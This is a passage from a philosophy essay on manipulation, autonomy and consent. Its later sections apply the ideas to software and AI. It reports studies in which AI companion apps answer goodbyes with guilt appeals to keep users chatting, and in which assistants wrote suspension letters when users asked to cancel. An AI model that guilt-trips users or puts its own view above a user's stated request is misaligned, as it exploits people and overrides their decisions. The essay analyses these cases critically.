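Defenders of the link between manipulation and autonomy can also use a broader notion of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that false beliefs and pressure may leave people's values and ability to reason intact but make them less able to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen. Othello, for example, wants to punish an unfaithful wife but kills a faithful one, and in this sense he governs his life very badly. On this broader notion, however, bad luck also reduces autonomy. A tourist with an out-of-date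 map may fail to get where she wants to go, even though nobody has manipulated her.

People should also be careful about claiming that others have lost their autonomy because a surprising choice is weak evidence that somebody manipulated the person who made it. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015) describes many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objected, fairly or not, that Akerlof and Shiller inferred manipulation from purchases they considered irrational, and that this showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

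### Consent that fails without lost control

Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Her consent may be invalid even if she was in control when she agreed, because consent can fail even when the person who gives it reasons well. If you hand a robber your wallet to save your life, you have made a good decision, but he still has no right to the money.

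Deception can have the same effect. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that she needs a biopsy for her health, when he wants the tissue for his research. She weighs the risks carefully and signs the form. She has agreed to a procedure for her own benefit, so her agreement does not cover what he is doing, however well she reasoned.

It can also matter who did the manipulating. Suppose a patient's sister frightens her into having an operation with exaggerated stories about people who refused it. The surgeon knows nothing about this, describes the risks accurately and operates. He seems entitled to rely on her signed consent, so long as she is calm enough to understand what he tells her. If he had told her the stories himself, he would not be entitled to rely on it, even if she were no more frightened.

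Manipulation can invalidate consent in at least two ways. It may leave the patient unable to make her own decision, in which case it doesn't matter who caused the problem. Or the person who obtained her consent may have used means that disqualify him from relying on it. Faden, Beauchamp and King's scale of controlling influences fits the first problem much better than the second.

### Helping someone keep a resolution

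If consent can fail without loss of control, perhaps manipulation can also be wrong without loss of control. Harm probably makes many cases of manipulation worse, but it cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong, since people also object to manipulation that was meant to benefit them and did.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry imagines that Tonya is a captured terrorist and that Irving, her interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where she hid a bomb. On one view, his act is pro tanto wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even though saving lives counts for more, so he should use an honest method if one would work as well. Another view is that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but in some situations the presumption disappears and it is not wrong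 at all. Marcia Baron combines the two views. For example, a feint in football is not wrong at all, while other manipulation is wrong to some degree but may be justified.

Suppose Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is later tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. The entry doesn't specify how, so suppose he falsely tells her that someone else has moved in with her partner. Tonya does what she had decided to do, and is probably freer in later years as a result. Even so, many people would think it better if Irving had found an honest way to help.

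That judgement is awkward for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy. They could deny that Irving did anything even slightly wrong, or say that his lie reduced Tonya's autonomy for an evening but increased it overall, which would explain why it is regrettable but justified. The second answer will not satisfy people who think we may not undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

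A change to the story suggests that the loss of rational control is not what matters most. Suppose that when Tonya left, she asked Irving to tell her anything, true or false, that would keep her from going back, much as Homer's Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Irving then tells the same lie and she believes it. Her reasoning is no better than in the original story, but he has her permission, so most of the complaint against him disappears.

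Someone who favours the autonomy view could reply that Irving's lie is now part of Tonya's own plan, so she is governing herself with his help. This seems right, but it means that whether he undermines her autonomy depends on who authorised the influence, and no longer on how well her capacities were working at the time.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection is that it replaces people's choices about their own lives, which they are likely to know more about, with the choices of outsiders. As stated, only the Kantian objection requires a loss of agency. The welfarist objection requires that an outsider is in effect deciding, and it is weaker when the outsider sees the situation more clearly than the person manipulated,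 as Irving may.

### Operating a person

Kantians can object to the manipulator's attitude, which treats a person as a device to operate, without claiming that manipulation takes agency away. Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers, and Thomas Hill finds in Kant's discussion of respect the idea that we should reason with people instead of manipulating them by nonrational techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against following Kant too closely here, because if respect meant addressing people only as unemotional reasoners, it would rule out every appeal to emotion, including a friend's plea to think of the children.

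Massimo Renzo's version avoids this problem, because he thinks manipulation is wrong in that it uses someone's capacity to act on reasons to serve the manipulator's ends. Irving's end is the one Tonya chose for herself, so the account may seem not to apply to him. Renzo replies that paternalistic manipulators make the target's happiness their own end, but impose it on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. He can presumably also accept that Tonya's earlier request makes a difference, since Irving would then be imposing nothing.

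Kate Manne observes in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* that friends constantly try to cheer each other up and calm each other down. Usually this is part of what makes them good friends, but sometimes it seems objectionable, and then we call it manipulative. Patricia Greenspan thinks that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. She adds that autonomy is less central in close personal relationships, although it still places important constraints on them. Her approach explains why a salesman may do things that a sister may not, even if both affect your thinking equally.

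### Cohen's machine metaphor

Cohen (2025) also thinks that manipulation resembles operating a device, but he does not think this makes it wrong. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* argues that rational persuasion is so mixed up with other kinds of influence, such as tone and timing, that we cannot identify manipulation by contrasting the two. Instead, we see an influence as manipulation when it seems to fit the image of someone working a machine, a metaphor Cohen calls "mechanification". If the details of an ordinary influence change gradually, at some point we start to see it this way.

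Two cases show how small the change can be. A man hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party. In the first case, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully describes the useful contacts she could make there, while privately hoping that she will bring her friend. In the second, he approaches Dina and tells her the same things, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen sees manipulation only in the second case, and points out that Gorin's definition, on which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons, includes nothing to suggest that who started the conversation might matter. One could reply that in the second case Dina may well take the advice as a sign of interest in her, a false belief that he would be exploiting. But it is hard to think of a single definition that handles both cases and also covers nagging.

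Cohen therefore treats manipulation as a cluster concept, like a family whose members share various features although no feature belongs to them all. He lists ten criteria, which amount roughly to the following:

1. what kind of intention the influencer has, and especially whether it is to work the person like a mechanism
2. how intense that intention is
3. whether the influencer gets into the target's head
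4. whether the influence exploits a psychological vulnerability
5. whether it bypasses or subverts rational control
6. how far it lacks transparency
7. how it affects the target, especially if the effect is unwanted
8. whether the influencer acts for his or her own sake
9. whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan
10. whether the influence is more than people would normally expect in the situation

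None of these criteria is necessary for manipulation. The more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case, and there is no sharp boundary. Iago meets nearly all of them. Daphne, who led Gabby from one option to the next with sensible reasons, gets into Gabby's head, hides her plan and uses Gabby as a pawn, but does not subvert Gabby's reasoning. A child who nags for ice cream meets few of the criteria, which may be why people disagree about whether nagging is manipulation.

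Felicia Ackerman proposed a similar view in 1995. She wrote that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness", because it is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and the inhibition of rational deliberation, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Unlike Cohen's list, hers includes being unethical. Cohen also adds the metaphor to explain what holds the features together.

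On either view, manipulation does not require a loss of rational control, although such a loss makes an influence a clearer case of manipulation. In an example from Cohen, manipulation even protects the target's reasoning. Michael wants to advise Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree until the market improves. The advice is excellent, and he plans to follow it himself. But he knows that Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he gives the advice in a flat voice to hide his enthusiasm. Cohen thinks Michael acts manipulatively. If so, his manipulation leaves Rachel with more control over her decision than openness would have.

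### Is manipulation usually bad?

Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad, and that it seems so only because the most extreme examples are bad. He gives examples from an ordinary morning. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to get yourself out of bed. Your small daughter refuses to take off her pyjamas, so you tell her that dressing faster than you will prove she is grown up. You text a sensitive colleague a slightly dramatic explanation of why you are late, and you greet your grumpy landlord cheerfully to stay on his good side.

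Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, denies that seeing people through the machine metaphor means disrespecting them as mere objects. He argues that playing with someone is not disrespectful, though it often involves influencing them without giving them reasons. Politeness and the protection of people's privacy also often depend on manipulation, and both express respect. Cohen compares this sort of manipulation to a lubricant that reduces social friction. In politics, he argues, manipulation has a legitimate part in mobilising people, in negotiation and even in public deliberation, since it can overcome people's unwillingness to hear information they need to reason together.

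How convincing this is depends partly on what we count as manipulation. Many people would not call the fast alarm clock or the greeting on the stairs manipulation. Cohen himself says that smiling at a clerk to get better service is normally not manipulative, and the difference between the clerk and the landlord is slight. Without the mildest examples, the remaining cases look worse on average. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people usually call an influence manipulation partly to criticise it, and with a neutral definition we would still need to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

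Cohen's examples count against the simple explanation that manipulation is wrong because it damages reasoning. The colleague who reads the dramatic text message has a slightly false belief and a somewhat friendlier attitude than the facts support. It is hard to believe that she has been seriously wronged, or even wronged at all.

Some people also have few other ways to get what they want. Greenspan notes that manipulation is often recommended to women in a world where they cannot pursue their goals openly. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that prisoners may manipulate staff to quietly resist a system that has taken away their normal freedom. Having few alternatives may excuse the manipulator, but it does not make the manipulation less damaging to its target.

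### Gibert and the appeal to other rights

Sophie Gibert (2023) draws a more radical conclusion from harmless cases in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*. She rejects the view, which she calls the Reasoning View, that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. On her own Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the target has against interference. She does not think these are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

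*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes several of Gibert's counterexamples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness, hoping to win over the jury. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe until he tries a reckless shot. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. In each case someone reasons worse than he otherwise would, but Gibert thinks nobody is wronged.

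If Gibert is right about even one of these cases, losing rational control is not enough to make manipulation wrong. Parmer tries to defend the weaker claim that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning wrong simply as manipulation unless something exceptional justifies or exempts it. He points out that locking someone up is also wrong by default, yet we owe a hostage taker no apology for locking him up or for manipulating him. He thinks the ethics of courtroom and sales tactics are too disputed for Gibert to rely on her intuitions about them. If such tactics are permissible, he thinks the conventions of a competition may exempt them because the competition serves shared goods, such as knowledge or enjoyment. On this account, the player taunted during a basketball game has no complaint, but he would have one if a colleague taunted him at work.

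Parmer also discusses a case that is hard for Gibert. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert replies that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference and seems to introduce the right when she needs it. He adds that she needs to explain why people so often complain of manipulation if something else is always the real offence.

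The first objection is fair, though a right not to be misled is not unusual. Guilt trips are a harder test for Gibert. Mike's daughter Janice has no obvious right not to hear how frightened he would be if she travelled, or not to feel guilty about it. Gibert must either find a right that Mike infringes or conclude that he did nothing wrong beyond being a difficult father. Some people will readily accept the second answer.

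Renzo, who criticises Gibert in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), has an alternative that does not depend on finding another right. If manipulators wrong people by turning their practical agency to someone else's ends, Molly wrongs Tom in this way even if his capacity to reason is intact. Gibert's view, however, handles Tonya's request to Irving naturally, since people can usually waive their rights.

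### A right against mental interference

In *Protecting Minds*, Thomas Douglas (2026) develops the kind of theory of rights that Parmer finds missing in Gibert, though for a different purpose. He argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, just as they have one against interference with their bodies. This right protects them against actions that significantly alter their mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. For example, if someone slips you a drug that makes you trust him, the drug works equally well whether or not he is trustworthy.

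Douglas gives two arguments for this right. The first is that the right best explains why the influences in a series of imagined cases seem wrong. The second is that if we own ourselves, we own our minds, and ownership implies a right against interference. The second argument will persuade only people who already accept self-ownership, and many philosophers do not.

The clearest infringements are interventions that physically change someone's brain states without consent. Douglas thinks some psychological influences can also infringe the right, including subliminal images and the conditioning in loot boxes (bundles of random prizes in computer games). An interference may be worse when the mental state it alters is more important. Douglas suggests that a state can be important because many others depend on it, as with a belief in the scientific method, or because the person identifies with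 it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. He is unsure whether side effects count. If I secretly put a mood-boosting drug in your coffee and your better mood leads you to take up model trains, it is unclear whether your new passion makes my interference worse.

The psychologists violated this right when they replaced Sweet Sally's values overnight. The friend in Theater probably violated it too by setting off your compulsion to check the stove, if the effect was significant enough. Irving's mood music is a borderline case because music can change a mood without giving any reason for it, but the change may be too small to matter.

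Much ordinary manipulation does not involve mental interference. Tom draws a sensible conclusion from what Molly tells him, and would draw a different one from different evidence. Smith leaves the admitting officer with a good reason to give him a bed. Daphne changes Gabby's mind only by offering reasons. Nagging usually works because the parent correctly sees that refusing will bring more nagging. Douglas can accept this, because he presents mental interference as a further category alongside manipulation, coercion and persuasion, not as a theory of manipulation.

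It is less clear whether Iago infringes the right. He destroys Othello's love for Desdemona, which is an extremely important mental state. But he does so largely by giving Othello false evidence when Othello asks for proof, and the love returns when the truth comes out. The jealousy that makes Othello accept such poor evidence is less sensitive to reasons than his love, so Iago may infringe the right to some extent. Most of what he does to Othello, though, is wrong for other reasons. He lies to Othello, who trusts him, and uses Othello's own judgement to get an innocent woman killed.

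## User control and manipulation by software and AI systems

A company accused of manipulating its users can reply that the users are in control, since nobody makes them open the app and they can close it whenever they like. Users can leave an app more easily than Tonya could get away from Irving's sulking.

This reply mixes up several kinds of control. Users may control whether they use a system, how they set it up, and what they finally decide to do. They may also have a fourth kind of control, knowledge of how the system works, which can help them allow for its influence. Suppose Tonya has a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend. She can close or delete it at any time. A menu lets her switch off emotional messages, and a help page explains that the company earns more when people chat for longer. One night she types that she is going to bed, and the app replies, "You're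 leaving already?" She feels guilty and stays for another twenty minutes. Tonya has all four kinds of control, but the app may still have manipulated her.

### Being free to leave

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested the six most-downloaded companion apps. They had a language model pose as a human user, exchange four messages with the app and then say goodbye. The apps answered 37% of 1,200 goodbyes with an emotional appeal to stay. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt, while others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot had supposedly taken. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that five of the six apps used such tactics. The researchers had predicted that Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would be an exception.

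A language model wrote the goodbyes, so these figures measure how the apps respond, not how often real users receive such replies. In records of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from about 12% on Flourish to 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. That share rose above half in the longest conversations, so heavy users probably encounter these replies most.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with ordinary replies. People usually do very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple may amount to a few messages. Participants stayed because they were curious, or because the reply annoyed them and they answered back, not because they were enjoying themselves.

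These users could all have left, so being free to leave does not rule out manipulation. The tactics are aimed at people who are already leaving. But the participants may not have lost much control. Someone who stays to tell a chatbot that it is being clingy has made a choice and may have enjoyed making the point. Tonya has a stronger case for saying she lost control. She had decided to sleep, but she stayed out of guilt towards something that most people assume has no feelings to hurt. The HBS AI Institute describes how companions that seem to need care can make users feel responsible for them. If this happened to Tonya, she lost some rational control, although she could easily have refused.

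Leaving is sometimes hard even when the off switch works. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein describes research on "product traps". University students wanted a substantial payment, perhaps $50 or $100, to give up social media for a month. But many said they would pay to have everyone in their group, themselves included, give it up together. Each student stays because the others do. The students may be reasoning well about a bad situation, as the admitting officer did when Smith left her no workable alternative. Unlike Smith, though, the platforms need not have planned the situation.

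### Settings and the final choice

A setting protects people only if they use it, and many never do. In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) thinks a default is not manipulative if whoever chose it hides nothing and makes it easy to opt out. But he also describes a social media company whose default feed shows each user whatever is most likely to keep that person online. Users can change most of the settings with some effort, and many would choose differently if they thought about it. He says we might well call such defaults a kind of trickery.

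The case is different if the user deliberately chose the setting. If Tonya had asked for a clingy companion because she enjoys the drama, the app's reply would be part of a game she had set up. She would have little reason to complain about it, just as she would have little reason to complain about a lie she had asked Irving to tell her. But the company cannot use this excuse merely because the app has a menu she has never opened.

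Some people choose sensible settings and then ignore them. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them installed screen-time warnings but happily dismisses them, while the other deleted email from a phone but keeps logging in through the browser. Both could have done this without being manipulated, but their experience suggests that someone can have control over a device and still lack self-control.

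Tonya also kept the final choice, so she did not suffer a loss of choice. But companies can do a great deal to people's decisions without removing that choice. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that steer people into decisions they would not otherwise make. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered nearly 2,000 Americans a data protection plan that was free for six months and then charged a monthly fee. They randomly assigned people to one of three designs:

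| Design | How people could decline | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | By choosing "decline" instead of "accept" | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | By passing over a recommended "accept" button, then giving a reason for declining | 26% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | By also sitting through timed screens about identity theft and answering a confusing question | 42% |

Raising the monthly fee from about $3 to about $9 made no significant difference. Everyone could refuse, but the designs probably affected people in different ways. Someone who accepts to escape the timed screens has given in to pressure, while someone who misreads the confusing question has not made the choice she thinks she made. The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without much backlash.

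Users of AI assistants may also approve something that does not carry out their decision. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that rely on their picture of a user from earlier conversations when she asks for something new. In an experiment with 360 people, some asked for a cancellation letter and received one that only requested a suspension, and 75% of them sent it. Many may have decided that a suspension was better, but eleven still said that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the request, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked for.

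Those eleven people could have read the letter more carefully or refused to send it. Yang concludes that having the final say over whether to use AI-written text does not by itself give people control over what they do with it. This seems right, and the same is true of contracts. Someone who chooses to sign a contract without noticing a clause has not chosen what that clause commits her to.

### Knowing how the system works

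In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether it could affect their emotions. Sunstein recounts that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts themselves, and that the same was true of negative posts. The effect was very small. Users could still log off or post whatever they liked, but they didn't know about the change, so they could not take it into account.

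Tonya's help page gives her some of the knowledge these users lacked. If manipulation had to be hidden, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold, a sufficiently clear explanation would rule it out. Klenk considers whether this idea could guide engineers who want to build non-manipulative generative AI systems. They would first need to know what has to be hidden. It might be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message was produced. If it is the last, all unlabelled AI-written text is manipulative, however harmless.

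Klenk's main objection is again that some manipulation is open. His examples include the "roach motel", a dark pattern that makes it tiresome to cancel a service. A customer searching for the cancellation page may know why it is hard to find. One can doubt that this is manipulation, since the tedium is a real drawback of cancelling that she may weigh correctly. Tonya's case does not raise this doubt, because she could read the help page, recognise the reply as a guilt trip, and still feel guilty enough to stay.

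Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation stopped being manipulation once people noticed it, the obvious remedy would be to train them to notice it, which would shift the burden from the manipulators to their targets. In a separate 2023 article on algorithmic transparency, he argues that disclosure can itself be manipulative if a company chooses it for its effect and not to help people understand. For example, a page headed "Why you are seeing this" might give the most reassuring factor and leave out the most important one.

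Recognising manipulation can still help people resist it. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), De Freitas and his colleagues found that people who perceived a manipulative intent behind the chatbot's reply were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. This is only a partial defence, because people also stayed out of anger at the reply, and noticing the tactic may cause that anger.

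Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, has more confidence in openness. He thinks a convincing ethical objection to a nudge is less likely if its purpose is legitimate and it is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. Klenk can accept this, because the claim depends on a legitimate purpose as well as on openness. A company that openly explains how it keeps people online against their better judgement is transparent, but its purpose is not legitimate.

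Klenk thinks bypassed rationality is no better as a criterion for designers. It covers a chatbot prompted to guilt-trip people into giving to charity, but he thinks it misses charm and peer pressure, and it is harder to test for than hiddenness. Combining several criteria would catch more cases, but engineers would then need several remedies. For instance, a disclaimer may address hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

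Engineers also can't simply filter out manipulative wording. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. Engineers could train a system on people's ratings of its messages, but people are not very good at spotting manipulation. Klenk therefore prefers to ask whether the aim of revealing reasons explains why the system uses a particular method. One possible test is to compare its message with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. In Tonya's case, it might have written "Good night", or reminded her of something she had asked it to mention. Klenk admits that on this approach all generative AI might be manipulative, which would make the criterion useless for telling good designs from bad ones.

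### Acting for no reason

Suppose Tonya opens a video feed to look for news of a friend. Another clip starts automatically, and she watches it, and then the next. She might be unable to give any reason for watching the sixth clip except that it came after the fifth.

Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that feeds often make people act for "nonreasons", considerations that do not really count in favour of what they do. Graff thinks this threatens two conditions of autonomy. The first is that people have the capacity to act for genuine reasons, which feeds may erode. The second is that their reasons fit their commitments and plans, but feeds encourage them to act on reasons that have little to do with the rest of their lives.

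Graff nevertheless argues against calling this manipulation. Standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and there may be none behind an algorithm's choice of clips. If Graff is right, Tonya can lose rational control without anyone manipulating her. The same happened to Natalie, on a far larger scale, when the electromagnetic storm changed her values.

We can easily exaggerate how often this happens. A person who watches silly videos for half an hour to relax after a hard day has a good reason for doing so. Not every action has to fit a larger plan, and someone who stops to listen to a street musician has not lost any autonomy worth worrying about. Graff's second condition is more convincing as a criticism of habits that fill a large part of someone's week with things she does not care about.

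### Systems without intentions

Graff's conclusion depends on the assumption, shared by most philosophers, that manipulation requires an intention or an attitude. Jongepier and Klenk explain its appeal with an example from Marcia Baron. It would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you had not meant to and had not realised you were doing it. If the assumption is right and software has no intentions, software can at most be a tool that people use to manipulate each other. That is often the right description. If the company's staff wrote Tonya's message to keep her online, the staff manipulated her, not the software.

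Software may use a dark pattern without anyone intending to manipulate users. Klenk describes automated A/B testing, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and then adopts the one that gets the best results. A shop owner who uses it may want only to sell more and never learn that the winning design contains a dark pattern.

In *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of the book edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest three ways to make sense of manipulation by machines. We could argue that the ordinary concept of manipulation already covers it, say that machines don't really manipulate people but that it is useful to talk as if they did, or change the concept to serve our purposes better. Klenk cites Sven Nyholm in connection with the second idea.

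Pepp and colleagues build on accounts that define manipulation by its effect on the target. On Anne Barnhill's account, for example, manipulation makes the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. These accounts do not mention the manipulator's state of mind, but without some restriction they count too many influences as manipulation. Suppose Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks, mistakes a streak of mud on the pavement for a crack and becomes anxious. The mud has given her a false belief and an unsuitable emotion, but it has not manipulated her. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a feature's influence on someone counts as manipulation only if the feature is there partly because it tends to influence people in that way.

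The Facebook algorithm shows a user an advertisement partly because she is likely to click on it, whereas the worry that cracks cause people does not explain why the mud came to look like one. Pepp and colleagues think the condition also fits people who are unaware of their motives, such as Joan, since the guilt her gifts cause in her relatives helps to explain why she gives them.

So whether Tonya's app manipulates her depends on why it produced that reply. The condition is met if the company trained the chatbot on what kept people talking, but not if the chatbot merely reproduced a common line from romantic fiction that would have appeared whatever its effect on users. De Freitas and colleagues counted the apps' replies, but a count alone doesn't show why the apps produced them.

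This condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. A seat-belt alarm, for example, also exists because of its effect on drivers but does not manipulate them. Pepp and colleagues propose combining the condition with an account like Barnhill's. On the combined view, a machine can manipulate someone without intending anything, but only if her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short in some way. Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour the third approach, partly because regulators could more easily assess a system's effects on people than anyone's intentions.

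In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk instead starts from the target, arguing that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whatever the source of the injustice. Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been a machine, and he could still complain about how he came to believe Desdemona was unfaithful even if she really had been. If a bad dream had convinced him, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. So on this account manipulation requires neither an intention nor a faulty state of mind.

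The account depends heavily on what counts as explaining behaviour "in the right way". Someone who takes a job in another town because a local employer discriminated against her has acted because of an injustice, but nobody would say she was manipulated. Klenk recognises that not every explanation will do. He also has to find an injustice in harmless cases such as flirting, and replies that the injustice may be trivial. This makes the account hard to refute but also hard to apply to Tonya's chatbot. We would first have to decide whether "You're leaving already?" wrongs her, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the account.

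### What the legal tests require

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The prohibition applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

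Of the techniques the Act prohibits, only the subliminal ones are hidden by definition. An explanatory passage in the Act also mentions techniques that people are aware of but are "not able to control or resist". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that a system may be prohibited even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for example, if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' feedback. This is a broad reading of "purposefully", though it fits Pepp and colleagues' view that what matters is why the system behaves as it does.

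The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is not prohibited, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Tonya's lost twenty minutes would not meet the requirement either. An app that kept a depressed teenager awake night after night might, since the Act allows for harm that builds up over time.

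Sunstein sets out eight definitions of manipulation and suggests that the last may be the best available for law and policy. It defines manipulation as influence that is intended to affect thought or action, does not involve lies or deception, and does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He drops an earlier requirement of trickery because some guilt trips involve none. He also does not require harm, since someone might be manipulated into buying a car that she ends up enjoying. He admits that the definition is a bit too broad, because treating adults like children fails to respect their capacity to choose but does not necessarily manipulate them.

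It is possible to fail to respect a person's capacity for judgement without damaging it. For example, a company that tries to rush a customer with false urgency fails to respect her judgement even if she stays calm and decides well. So Sunstein's definition, unlike the AI Act, does not require that anyone's decision-making be impaired.

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues that people have a moral right against manipulation. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban could be vague and cover too much. He would begin with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, and he compares these to theft.

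| Test | Impaired decision-making | Hiddenness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Required, as an aim or an effect | Required only for subliminal techniques | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Sunstein's definition | Not required, though the influence must fail to respect the capacity to choose | Not required | Not required |
| Sunstein's first legal prohibitions | Not a stated condition | Present in some examples, such as hidden terms | Loss of money or time in his main examples |

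Neither Article 5(1)(a) nor Sunstein's definition exempts a system just because users can switch it off. In the interview, Sunstein does support rules that make a service as easy to leave as it was to join. Such rules would help the customer looking for the cancellation page but would do little for Tonya, who could already close her app with one tap.
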